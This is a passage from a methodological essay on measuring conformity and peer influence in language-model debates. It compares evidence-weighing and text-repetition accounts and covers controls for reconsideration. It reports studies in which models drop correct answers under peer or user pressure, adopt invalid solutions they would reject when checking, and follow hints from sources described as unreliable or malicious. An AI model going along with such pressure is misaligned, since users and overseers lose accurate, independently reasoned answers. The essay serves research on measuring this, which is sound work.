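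Difficulty also affects how much peers actually influence a model. Soffer and colleagues found less conformity on tasks the models could solve more reliably. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites earlier studies that linked conformity to task difficulty, prior agreement with the peers and the model's confidence relative to theirs. Hard questions therefore tend to be the ones on which groups split evenly and learners are easiest to sway, while easy questions produce most of the near-unanimous groups. The middle of the curve then describes different questions from the ends, much as the two halves of the simulated preference curve came from different runs.

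Scripted peers solve this problem too. For live debates, the best substitute is to run each question many times and compare only runs of the same question. The peers' first answers will vary by chance from run to run. If the peers don't influence the learner, this variation won't predict the learner's second answer, and the curve within each question will be flat. The comparison should use the peers' first-round answers, because the learner may have influenced their later ones.

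A multilevel model doesn't make this correction automatically. It usually assumes that a question's intercept, a_q, is unrelated to the peer shares observed on that question, but in a live debate the two are closely related because both reflect the language model's preference. The analyst should add each question's average value of m, the rescaled peer share, as a separate predictor. The coefficient on m then measures the response to departures from that average.

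A simpler check is to pair each learner's second answer with the peers' answers from a different run of the same question. The learner never saw those answers, so it can't have responded to them. If the re-paired data give nearly the same curve as the real data, the curve is little evidence that the learner responded to the particular answers it was shown.

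## Sigmoids produced by weighing evidence or by repeated text

With scripted peers and a balanced design, an experimenter can rule out pooling, hubs and shared difficulty. An S-shaped curve then reflects a real response to the peers' answers, but not necessarily deference. The agent may treat the answers as evidence about which is right, or it may be more likely to write an answer that appears many times in its prompt. Either process can lift the response curve above the copying line, which counts as conformist bias by the usual definition.

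### Agreement as evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset, and each peer is right with probability q, independently of the others. Let a be the number of peers who say A and b the number who say B. If A is correct, the chance of this split is proportional to q^a (1 − q)^b. If B is correct, it is proportional to (1 − q)^a q^b. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds on A, and the logarithm of those odds is

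ln[P/(1 − P)] = (a − b) ln[q/(1 − q)].

Here P is the probability that A is correct, given the peers' answers. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 3 against 1 gives the same P as 12 against 10. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves a more general version in which each judge has its own accuracy. Each vote then adds or subtracts that judge's ln[q/(1 − q)], which is zero for a judge who is right half the time. A prior belief in one answer adds a constant.

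The agent still has to turn P into an answer. If it always picks the more probable answer, it follows every majority of peers whose accuracy is above 1/2, and its response curve is a step. If it says A with probability P, which is called probability matching, the curve is logistic. A language model sampled at a temperature of 1 would do probability matching if the probabilities it gave to the answers equaled their chances of being right.

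With n peers, a − b equals nm, where m is the rescaled peer share that runs from −1 to 1. The formula is therefore the tanh curve with no prior preference and

β = (n/2) ln[q/(1 − q)].

For peers who are right 60% of the time, a probability matcher adopts the majority's answer at these rates:

| Majority's share | 5 peers | 10 peers | 20 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
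| 100% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The same reasoner produced all three columns. It adopts an 80% majority's answer 77% of the time among five peers, below the copying line, and 92% of the time among ten, above it. An experimenter would therefore conclude that it has a conformist bias after testing it with ten peers, but not after testing it with five. In a debate among five agents, each agent has four peers, and a three-to-one majority puts this reasoner above the line only if the peers are more than about 63% accurate.

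*Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* (Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja, 2011) derived this curve for animals choosing between two places and compared it with data on three-spined sticklebacks. In the simplest experiment, groups of two, four or eight fish chose between two identical refuges after resin replicas of fish had moved toward one or both. One parameter, the ratio q/(1 − q), was enough to fit all 19 combinations of group size and replicas. A ratio of 2.5 fitted these data and two further sets of experiments well, as if each fish assumed the others were right about 71% of the time.

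Any process that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each animal on one side would fit equally well, so the good fit doesn't show that sticklebacks calculate probabilities. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja mention that other researchers had already used a similar function to describe Pharaoh's ants, without deriving it from estimation.

In *A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning*, Perreault, Moya and Boyd (2012) modelled learners that combine social and other cues in a single Bayesian inference. They concluded that a conformist bias should be a universal aspect of social learning. If so, conformist copying is how a learner that weighs evidence behaves, not an alternative to weighing evidence. But the conclusion doesn't extend to every agent that uses Bayes' rule. The probability matcher with five peers uses it, and its curve never rises above the copying line.

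The derivation also assumes that the peers answered independently. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja dropped this assumption in a version where each animal may have followed those that chose before it. Late followers then provide little information, while an animal that goes against the crowd has probably noticed something. In some sequences the model favours the option that fewer animals have chosen. An agent that reasoned this way in a debate would give more weight to first-round answers than to later ones, but would still take a late dissenter seriously.

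### Repetition as a push on the answer's score

A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the word's logit. When there are only two answers, the log-odds of A are therefore A's logit minus B's. Suppose the logits are u_A and u_B when the prompt lists no peers, and that every appearance of an answer in the prompt adds a constant c to its logit. After a appearances of A and b of B,

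ln[P/(1 − P)] = (u_A − u_B) + c(a − b).

This has the same form as the Bayesian formula, with c in place of ln[q/(1 − q)] and u_A − u_B in place of the prior belief. A push of 0.405 per appearance reproduces every figure in the table above, although the calculation doesn't involve peers or their accuracy. Fitting β and h therefore can't distinguish the two formulas, however much data the analyst collects. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't help either, because halving it doubles the log-odds in both.

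There is good evidence that a single suggestion adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. They sampled three small open-weight models 200 to 500 times per question in each condition. On average, the suggestion raised the log-odds by about the same amount whether the model had given that answer 10% or 90% of the time without it. The relative proportions of the other answers hardly changed. The dog was about as persuasive as the friend, and in two of the models its suggestion shifted the log-odds by at least 2 on average.

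Bayes' rule also gives a constant shift for a source of fixed accuracy, so the constancy fits both accounts. The dog's influence is harder to explain as weighing evidence.

There is less support for the idea that each further appearance adds the same amount. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems with one or two messages that proposed an answer. In every model, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. Exact repeats added almost nothing for most models. A calculator message with a wrong answer shifted Llama-3.1-8B's log-odds for that answer against the correct one by 15.5 when it appeared once and by 14.9 when it appeared eight times.

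The two studies also differ on how much weight the model's original preference keeps. Both formulas give it full weight and add the peers' contribution. Guo and colleagues found roughly this, with a weight on the original log-odds between 0.9 and 1.1. Kawada and Kellis found weights of only 0.20 to 0.64 in arithmetic, so a proposed answer partly displaced the preference instead of adding to it. The results may differ because Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities directly where the answer would appear, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned.

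An experimenter can check for additivity by plotting the log-odds, instead of the probability, against a − b. If every repeat adds the same amount, the plot is a straight line. If each repeat adds less than the last, the plot is a curve that is shallower near an even split and steeper near unanimity. If repeats add nothing, a single dissenter cancels any majority, because each answer counts only once.

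### Why uncertain models copy more

An early finding was that language models conform more when they are unsure. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had up to nine scripted participants give the same wrong answer before the model's turn. They tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. When answering alone, models had been more confident on the questions where they never conformed (p < 0.001). Across MMLU's 57 subjects, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also conformed more where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78.

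Both formulas produce this pattern without any learning strategy, although students of cultural evolution call it "copy when uncertain" and often treat it as one. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a wrong answer raises its probability from 1% to 7% if the model was nearly sure the answer was wrong, but from 30% to 76% if the model was undecided. To show that an agent relies on its peers more when it is unsure, the analyst has to show that the shift in log-odds itself grows with uncertainty. Guo and colleagues found that the shift stayed roughly level, so in their models uncertainty seems to matter only through the conversion from log-odds to probability.

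The same arithmetic makes a model most likely to adopt the mistakes it was already inclined to make. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most frequent wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong answers of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B adopted its most frequent wrong answer in 94% of trials and the others in 47%. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 65% and 7%. In a debate among copies of one model, peers often make the same mistakes the learner is inclined to make, so a careful reasoner would give those answers less weight.

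*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* shows how strong this effect is in current systems. In October 2026 its authors tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten fill-in-the-blank sentences. Each model first completed every sentence 100 times without a list of options. It then chose between two candidate words, with two fillers as further options, first alone and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all given the word it had chosen less often. When the model's most frequent word was one of the two candidates, ten participants raised the choice of the other word by these amounts:

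| Word the participants gave | Average increase |
|---|---|
| One the model had also written often | 49 points |
| One it had never written, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| One it had never written, moderately close | 24 points |
| One it had never written, far in meaning | 0 points |

Both formulas are consistent with the zero in the last row. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in a million, and each peer adds 0.405 to its log-odds. After ten unanimous peers, the probability is still about 1 in 17,000. An experiment that uses only absurd wrong answers could therefore miss conformity in an agent that readily follows its peers elsewhere.

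The effect of group size is harder to explain. Under both simple formulas, ten unanimous peers should shift the log-odds twice as far as five. Wherever the participants had an effect, it grew from one participant to five, but between five and ten the average changed by less than 3 points, and for GPT-6 Sol the effect shrank. The average may have levelled off because five participants were enough to shift a model's answer completely on some sentences, while no number would have been enough on others.

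The models may also have discounted the additional participants, which can be perfectly rational. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard result for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ with one another. Together, k such sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.67 and ten are worth 1.82, so doubling the group adds only 9%. A reader that treats its peers as correlated would therefore barely notice the move from five to ten. But a text mechanism in which each repeat adds less than the last would also level off, so the plateau rules out only the simplest version of each account.

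*Flag Game* (2026) varied the agent's own evidence directly. Agents had to identify a country from a cropped piece of its flag, with eight memory entries that ranged from all supporting the target country to all supporting another. When the crop fitted only the target, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept choosing it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted more readily toward the entries in memory. When the crop fitted several countries, GPT-5.4 often switched to ones that matched the crop but that no memory entry supported. Counting votes or repetitions would not produce those answers, so GPT-5.4 seems to have combined the messages with what it could see. The other three models followed the memory more literally, switching between the two countries it supported.

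### Labels, positions and copying circuits

Language models favour frequent and recent text even where no one is giving an opinion. When a prompt contains several labelled examples and asks for the label of a new one, models tend to choose either the label of the last example or the label that most of the examples have. Researchers call the second tendency majority-label bias. A list of peers' answers looks much like such a prompt.

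Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in their conformity prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention concentrated on the repeated answer choice. They then replaced the list of identical answers with a single line in which the organiser reported that all the earlier participants had chosen that answer. Conformity fell substantially, although the group was just as unanimous and the prompt still showed how many had answered. This favours the text account, but the change also made the organiser the speaker instead of the participants.

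A message's position also affects its weight. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, all nine models gave more weight to the later of two messages. This recency effect can look like sophisticated reasoning, because a late dissenter is the most informative peer if the others have been following one another, but is also the last one in the transcript. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can state the order in which the peers answered but list their answers in a different order.

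Kawada and Kellis also traced how a proposed answer reaches the output. They replaced the model's internal activity at one position in the prompt with activity from another run and measured how the final answer changed. In the early layers, the decision depended on the position where the proposed number appeared. At 79% of the network's depth in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% in Qwen3-8B, the position of the answer became more important. Showing a number raised its score far more than it lowered the correct answer's score, and in Llama the increase was nine times the decrease. This resembles the additive formula, in which each appearance affects only the answer it names.

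However, the models respond to an answer because the prompt offers it as an answer to the question, not merely because it appears there. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama's rate of accepting it fell from 86% to 33%. Qwen was an exception, since the unrelated number gained more than the proposed one. Guo and colleagues found that "the answer is not (X)" lowered X's log-odds by 3.1 in one model and 1.5 in another, whereas a mechanism that merely counted appearances of X would have raised them.

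A copying circuit doesn't by itself show that the model isn't weighing evidence either, because an agent must read its peers' answers to weigh them. Kawada and Kellis's logic puzzles, where checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one, provide a stronger objection to the idea that models weigh evidence. All twelve models adopted invalid solutions 93% to 100% of the time. When asked separately to check the same solutions, with room for working, eleven of them rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution when solving, even though it rejected all of them when checking. The models usually wrote very little working before they adopted an answer, which may be why they didn't reject the invalid ones.

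### Manipulations that separate the two accounts

The accounts differ once the experimenter changes something other than the peer share. These are the predictions for a probability matcher that believes what the prompt tells it, and for a mechanism that only adds up appearances of each answer:

| Change to the prompt | Weighing evidence | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' stated accuracy rises from 60% to 90% | Push per peer rises from 0.41 to 2.20 | No change |
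| Stated accuracy is 50% | Flat curve | No change |
| Stated accuracy is 40% | Curve slopes downward | No change |
| One peer posts its answer three times | Counts as one | Counts as three |
| One line reports three peers' answers | Counts as three | Counts as one |
| Twice as many peers at the same share, one line each | β doubles | β doubles |
| The same lines without any peers | Depends on what the lines appear to be | No change |

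Varying the peers' stated accuracy is the most direct test, but at least one value has to be 50% or lower. A reasoner that always picks the more probable answer follows the majority as often at 60% as at 90%, so an unchanged curve between the two is little evidence of conformist copying. At 50% the peers' answers carry no information, and below 50% the minority is more likely to be right.

Guo and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of a single predictor on questions with four options, where chance is 25%. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the push toward the predictor's answer should grow by 5.89 units of log-odds. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B, so both models took reliability into account, but far too little. Both still moved toward the suggested answer when the prompt described the predictor as right at the rate of chance, or never right. Even a hint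 from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small positive effect on average.

Larger models also respond to a source's stated accuracy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They told each model what percentage of previous questions a source had answered correctly, then had the source endorse a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer more often as the stated percentage rose. The wording was otherwise the same, so repetition alone can't explain the increase. But the increase doesn't show that the models shifted by the right amount, and each prompt had one source instead of a divided group.

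The formula for β gives a benchmark for divided groups. With four peers who are each right 60% of the time, a probability matcher has a β of 0.81. If a model is told its peers are this accurate and has a β of 2, its curve is steeper than their accuracy justifies, unless the model always chooses the likelier answer. Telling the same model that its peers are right 50% of the time distinguishes these possibilities, because a model that chooses the likelier answer then has no reason to join the majority.

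**Duplicated and shared sources.** Copies of one report contain no more information than the original. Agents that share a base model, a prompt template or a set of documents fall between copies and independent sources, since they tend to make the same errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes weighting such a group as about one vote. An experimenter can keep the answers fixed and vary only what the prompt says about the peers, for example that all four consulted the same document or that each consulted a different one. An agent that weighs evidence should have a flatter curve when the peers consulted the same document.

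Shao and colleagues measured this with prompts that each contained six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Every report was 65% reliable. Each prompt also included how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

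When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the exact probabilities without help. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse, by almost exactly the error that rule introduces. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies, as one would expect from a model that counts copies as separate evidence. However, the prompts supplied every number needed for the calculation, so the results show what these models can work out. The models may do something simpler when they see four unexplained answers in a debate.

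With less explicit prompts, repetition has a large effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the models at first trusted a government source over social media. When two tables from social media sources contradicted one from the government, every model preferred the social media version. When a single table contained the same majority, the models kept their original preference. Both cases had the same number of sources on each side, so the layout of the text made the difference. Telling Qwen models to consider credibility reduced the effect of one source's repetitions more than that of a true majority, which suggests that they could partly distinguish the two.

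**Group size at a fixed share.** Adding peers, each with its own line, can't separate the accounts, because the number of lines rises with the number of peers. Both simple formulas also predict that β grows in proportion to group size, but De Marzo and colleagues did not find this. The experimenter should instead vary the number of peers while keeping the amount of text constant. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which a single line reports that 1, 3, 5 or 9 friends, experts or other language models answered YES. If the response still grows with the number of peers reported, repetition can't be the cause.

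Even this format can mislead. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) gave agents a number of negative reports and a stated population of 40, 200 or 1,000. It detected no effect of population size when the prompt gave only the count. When the prompt stated the percentage, both model families tested took population size into account. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so an agent that weighed evidence consistently would have responded the same way to both.

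**The same lines without peers.** Hu and Qu inserted six lines stating a wrong answer between a model's first and second attempts at a question, and varied who appeared to be speaking. They tested six open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. These are the rates at which correct first answers became wrong:

| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Six neutral reminders with no answer | 19.7% |
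| "The answer is" an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Adding numbered people to the lines lowered the rate, and even the experts raised it by only 13 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on peers. It didn't depend on exact wording either, since paraphrased lines gave a rate of 65.9%. Hu and Qu conclude that benchmarks should first measure the effect without speakers and attribute only the increase above it to the source.

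The control doesn't isolate repetition completely, because a model may also treat the repeated text as evidence. It may reasonably take an unattributed "The answer is B" as information from whoever wrote the prompt, and six people with no stated expertise may seem less reliable than that writer. In a further test, Hu and Qu kept the six lines and changed only a short prefix. Attributing the lines to a random string changed the models' answers far less often than attributing them to a person, a database or a reference work. The models were therefore responding in part to the kind of source the text appeared to come from.

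An experiment can also test the two accounts in a case where they predict different majority answers. Suppose one line reports that agents 1, 3 and 4 answered A, while agents 2 and 5 each have a separate line for B, so that A has three peers on one line and B has two peers on two lines. With no prior preference and a push of 0.405 per peer or per line, the agent answers A 60% of the time if it counts peers and 40% if it counts lines. About 195 independent responses are enough to distinguish either rate from an even split, by the same calculation as for the copying line.

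By varying the layouts, the experimenter can estimate both effects together:

log-odds of answering A = u + w(a − b) + c(r − s),

where a and b are the numbers of peers for A and B, r and s are the numbers of lines that state each answer, and u is the agent's own preference. A large c means that repetition matters. A large w means that the number of peers matters, but both evidence and deference could be responsible. If the peers' answers are acting as evidence, w should follow their stated accuracy and fall to zero at 50%.

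## Separating peer influence from reconsideration and argument in debate

An agent may switch answers after a debate round because of *reconsideration*, meaning it would have switched if asked again without any peers. It may also switch because it saw its peers' answers, or because a peer's reasoning exposed a mistake in its own, which is what debate designers hope for. The transcript looks the same in all three cases.

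### Conforming to ratings that nobody saw

Reconsideration can look like conformity in people too. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, a computer generated a "group rating" up to three points higher or lower, which the students never saw. They rated the faces again half an hour later. A standard analysis still showed that their ratings had moved toward the generated ones (p < 0.001).

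The cause was regression to the mean. A student who gives a face an unusually high rating will probably give it a lower one next time. The computer also tended to set the group's rating below a student's high rating, because the scale left little room above it. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the effect disappeared.

Debates among copies of one model have the same problem. If four copies answer A and the fifth answers B, B is probably an unusual answer for that model, and the fifth copy may well say A on a second try. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found this pattern when users, rather than peers, challenged a model's moral verdicts. The researchers sometimes replayed a verdict that the model gave in only a minority of attempts. A confident objection then made nine of ten models return to their usual verdict more often, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage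 points, and other objections had a similar effect.

### One debate round in three versions

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the three causes in a debate among five copies of GPT-4o. The agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing each other's answers. They disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these lacked second-round records, which left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

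Each agent then answered again in three separate calls. In the *no-peer control*, the prompt contained the agent's earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider. The answers-only prompt added the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning prompt also added their reasoning. All three prompts used the same instruction.

| Response | Pairs | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
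|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in the no-peer control | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer there, but adopted a peer's after seeing answers only | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept its answer in both, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

With no peers in the prompt, 37.0% of the pairs changed. Of the 3,277 pairs that didn't change, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer in the answers-only version. Hao and colleagues call this 29.3% the strict-conformity rate. These switches include slightly more corrections than new errors, and about a third replaced one wrong answer with another.

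The 37% applies only to questions on which the agents disagreed. All five had received the same prompt at temperature 0, which doesn't quite guarantee identical answers. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) also found this with an open-weight model. By selecting disagreements, Hao and colleagues therefore selected the questions on which GPT-4o's answers varied most.

They also re-asked all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, including those with no disagreement. GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to "answer again". The smaller models that Hu and Qu tested lost 10.3% of their correct answers after a plain request to double-check, about half as many as after the six neutral reminders. The control should therefore use exactly the same instruction as the peer prompt and text of similar length. Otherwise the analyst will attribute the effect of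 the wording to the peers.

The rates also vary a lot between models. The last column here follows from the counts that Hao and colleagues give:

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Pairs | Changed without peers | Of the rest, adopted a peer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

The other two models had almost equal numbers of corrections and new errors, with 40 and 39 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39 and 37 for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often when it saw its peers' answers (47.8%) than when it didn't (74.1%). Subtracting the second rate from the first would give it a negative peer influence, even though it has the highest strict-conformity rate of the three. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers may have stabilized an otherwise erratic model.

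### Strict conformity and conformist bias

Hao and colleagues' definition of strict conformity requires an agent to adopt a peer's answer, but that answer need not be the majority's. An agent that copied one peer at random would count as strictly conforming whenever it had kept its answer in the control and then switched. An agent also counts if it goes against the majority by switching to the fourth peer's answer when the other three agree with it. At least 99 of the 960 cases were of this kind.

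Conformist bias depends on the switching rate at each peer share, which Hao and colleagues give for agents that had answered correctly and kept that answer in the control:

| Peers who disagreed | Random copier would switch | Switched to a peer's wrong answer, answers only | The same, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
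| 4 of 4 | 100% | 68.4% | 95.9% |

The answers-only rates are far below the copying line, but these agents all preferred their own answer, which lowers the curve. Averaging the two kinds of three-to-one split cancels this preference. When three peers agreed with the agent, it kept its answer at most 93.7% of the time. When three disagreed, it switched 41.6% of the time. The average is at most about 68%, below the copying line's 75%, so these agents show no conformist bias at that split.

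This test is rough because the three peers who disagreed may have given different wrong answers, and in a live group the evenly split questions are usually harder than the lopsided ones. But it shows that a strict-conformity rate of 29.3% is compatible with a response curve below the copying line. "Peer adoption after one unchanged re-asking" would be a more accurate name for the rate.

### The support experiment as a response curve

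Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment with scripted peers, which comes closer to a sigmoid test. They chose 250 questions and one agent for each, and varied how many of its four peers gave the correct answer. The peers gave no reasoning.

| Correct peers | Copying line | Agent gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 89.2% |

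The points lie below the line at one peer and above it at three, as they would for a conformist. A tanh curve fitted to the last three points has a majority force β of about 2.0, well above the boundary of 1.

However, the curve follows only the correct answer, which may be more convincing than the alternatives. A model that failed to find the right answer may still recognise it in a list. The result at the even split suggests this, because the agent gave the correct answer 61.2% of the time and a wrong one at most 38.8%, even if the other two peers shared one wrong answer and so gave it equal support.

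According to the paper's appendix, every agent had first given a wrong answer and repeated it in the no-peer control. In the first two conditions, none of the peers supported that answer. Three gave a second wrong answer (W), and the fourth gave either a third wrong answer or the correct one. The agent was therefore choosing mainly among answers it hadn't given itself, so attachment to its first answer can't explain why it preferred the correct one.

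The mirror-image experiment would use the same questions and first answers but plot how often the agent adopts W when zero, one, two or three peers give it. If only the peer share matters, the agent should adopt W about 89% of the time when three peers give it. If the correct answer is more convincing, the rate will be lower. The average rate for the two majorities will exceed the copying line only if W's rate is above 60.8%, because 60.8 and 89.2 average 75.

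Hao and colleagues already ran one condition of this experiment, in which three peers gave the wrong answer W and one gave the correct answer. But they report accuracy (14.0%) rather than how often the agent adopted W, so we know only that it did so at most 86.0% of the time. A cleaner version would divide the peers between two wrong answers, so that neither has the advantage of being correct.

The same paper also reports a partly reversed case, in which the model had first answered correctly, three anonymous peers gave a wrong answer, and one gave the correct answer. In 14,055 such cases, GPT-4o adopted the majority's answer 4.05% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 1.38%. The agents had given the correct answer themselves, and the cases included many questions on which all five agents had agreed, so these low rates don't show that correct majorities are 20 times as persuasive as wrong ones. On the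 disagreement questions, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 41.6% of the time when three of four peers disagreed, about ten times the rate above.

Other studies have compared unanimous wrong peers with unanimous correct ones:

| Study | Correct answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by correct peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, six named peers | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu, six numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
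| Hussain and Nielbo, four peers, MMLU | 22.8% | 59.6% |

The studies disagree on which direction is easier, and each compares questions the model got right with questions it got wrong. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions it got wrong are probably harder. A mirror-image experiment on the same questions would avoid this problem.

### Building a curve net of reconsideration

It may seem natural to subtract the no-peer switching rate from each point on the response curve. But a difference between two rates can't be compared with the copying line, which is a probability. It is better to subtract on the log-odds scale. Let c be the probability that the agent answers A in the no-peer control for a given question, and P the probability when the rescaled peer share is m. The analyst can then fit

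ln[P/(1 − P)] = k ln[c/(1 − c)] + d + bm.

Here k is the weight the agent keeps on its own leaning, d is any effect of an evenly split list of peers, and b/2 is the majority force β. Setting c to one half gives the net response curve, which describes how the agent would respond to a question on which it had no leaning.

For example, suppose an agent answers A 20% of the time in the control and 60% of the time when three of four peers say A. If k is 1, the peers have multiplied the odds on A by six, from 1/4 to 3/2. If the agent had no initial leaning, the same effect would give odds of 6 to 1, or a net rate of 86%. The actual rate of 60% is below the copying line, which is at 75% here, while the net rate is above it. An analyst should report both, since the usual definition of conformist bias concerns the actual rate and the net curve measures sensitivity to peers.

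The control matters most for live debates, where c and the peer share rise together across questions. When peers are scripted and their shares are randomly assigned, omitting c doesn't create a false response to peers, though including it makes the estimates more precise.

**One re-asking is a noisy baseline.** Hao and colleagues re-asked each agent once. Their counts for GPT-4o give this table:

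| | Kept its answer after seeing the peers' | Changed its answer after seeing the peers' |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer in the no-peer control | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed its answer in the no-peer control | 581 | 1,342 |

If the peers' answers had no effect, some agents would still change their answer in one call and not the other by chance, about equally often in each direction. The 581 agents that changed only without peers therefore indicate how large the noise could be. The number that changed only with peers was higher by 513, or 16% of the agents that kept their answer in the control. The true number of switches caused by peers could be higher, because peers who agreed with an agent may have kept it from changing. But in an unknown share of the 960 strict-conformity cases, the agent probably changed its answer through reconsideration and happened not to do so in the single control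 call.

A made-up case shows how large this part could be. Suppose the peers have no influence, half the agents change their answer on 60% of calls, and the other half do so on 10%. In one control call, 35% of agents change their answer. Of those that keep it, 25% will still change in the next call, and the analyst will count them as conforming whenever a peer happens to hold the new answer.

More control calls reduce the uncertainty about how often an agent changes its answer in the control condition. A single unchanged answer is statistically compatible with a chance of changing as high as 95%. Five unchanged answers lower that limit to 45%, and the 21 that Huang and Zhang collected for each moral question lower it to 13%. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* avoids relying on a single control answer by comparing whole distributions of answers,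 with and without other participants, over repeated trials.

**Keeping only stable agents biases the sample.** Even with a perfect control, an analyst who keeps only the agents that didn't change their answers keeps those with the firmest answers. Hussain and Nielbo's results on MMLU show how much this selection matters. They split models' correct answers into those the models kept when one peer gave a wrong answer and those they didn't. Four unanimous wrong peers then overturned 14.7% of the first group and 73.4% of the second. A strict-conformity rate is therefore measured on firmer answers in a model that often changes its answers than in one that seldom does, which makes the three models above hard to compare. Fitting c as a predictor keeps every agent in the analysis.

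No adjustment can isolate peer influence when models already change every answer in the control condition. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) reports how often models that had judged a harmless item safe changed their verdict to unsafe. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 6% of cases when peers were present but silent, and in 91% when there were six wrong peers. Mistral-7B and gemma-2-9B did so in 100% of cases even with silent peers, so the effect of wrong peers on these two models can't be measured on these items.

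### What the peers' reasoning adds

The peers' reasoning made GPT-4o's response steeper. When one peer disagreed with a correct agent, adding the reasoning made almost no difference to the switching rate (6.3% against 6.5%), but when all four disagreed, it raised the rate from 68.4% to 95.9%. The average over three-to-one splits rose from 68% with answers alone to about 77% with reasoning. That is slightly above the copying line, though sampling error could account for so small an excess.

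An agent could produce this steeper curve by judging arguments and ignoring the number of peers. Four peers who disagree with the agent give it four arguments, so it is more likely to find a persuasive one than if only one peer disagreed. In an ordinary debate, the number of arguments for an answer rises with the share of peers who hold it, so the curve can't show whether the agent is responding to the arguments or to the number of peers. An experimenter can separate the two effects by giving the agent exactly one written argument for each answer, however many peers hold it.

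In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) split the peers' messages into answers and reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone shifted the log-odds toward a disagreeing peer's answer by 0.59 compared with no message, and the reasoning alone shifted them by 1.31. The sum of the two effects matched the effect of the full message in that model, but was smaller than it in Llama-3.1-8B and larger in Gemma-4-E4B. The reasoning-only messages left out only the line stating the final answer. Worked solutions usually reach their result before the last line, so some of the effect attributed to the reasoning may still come from the answer.

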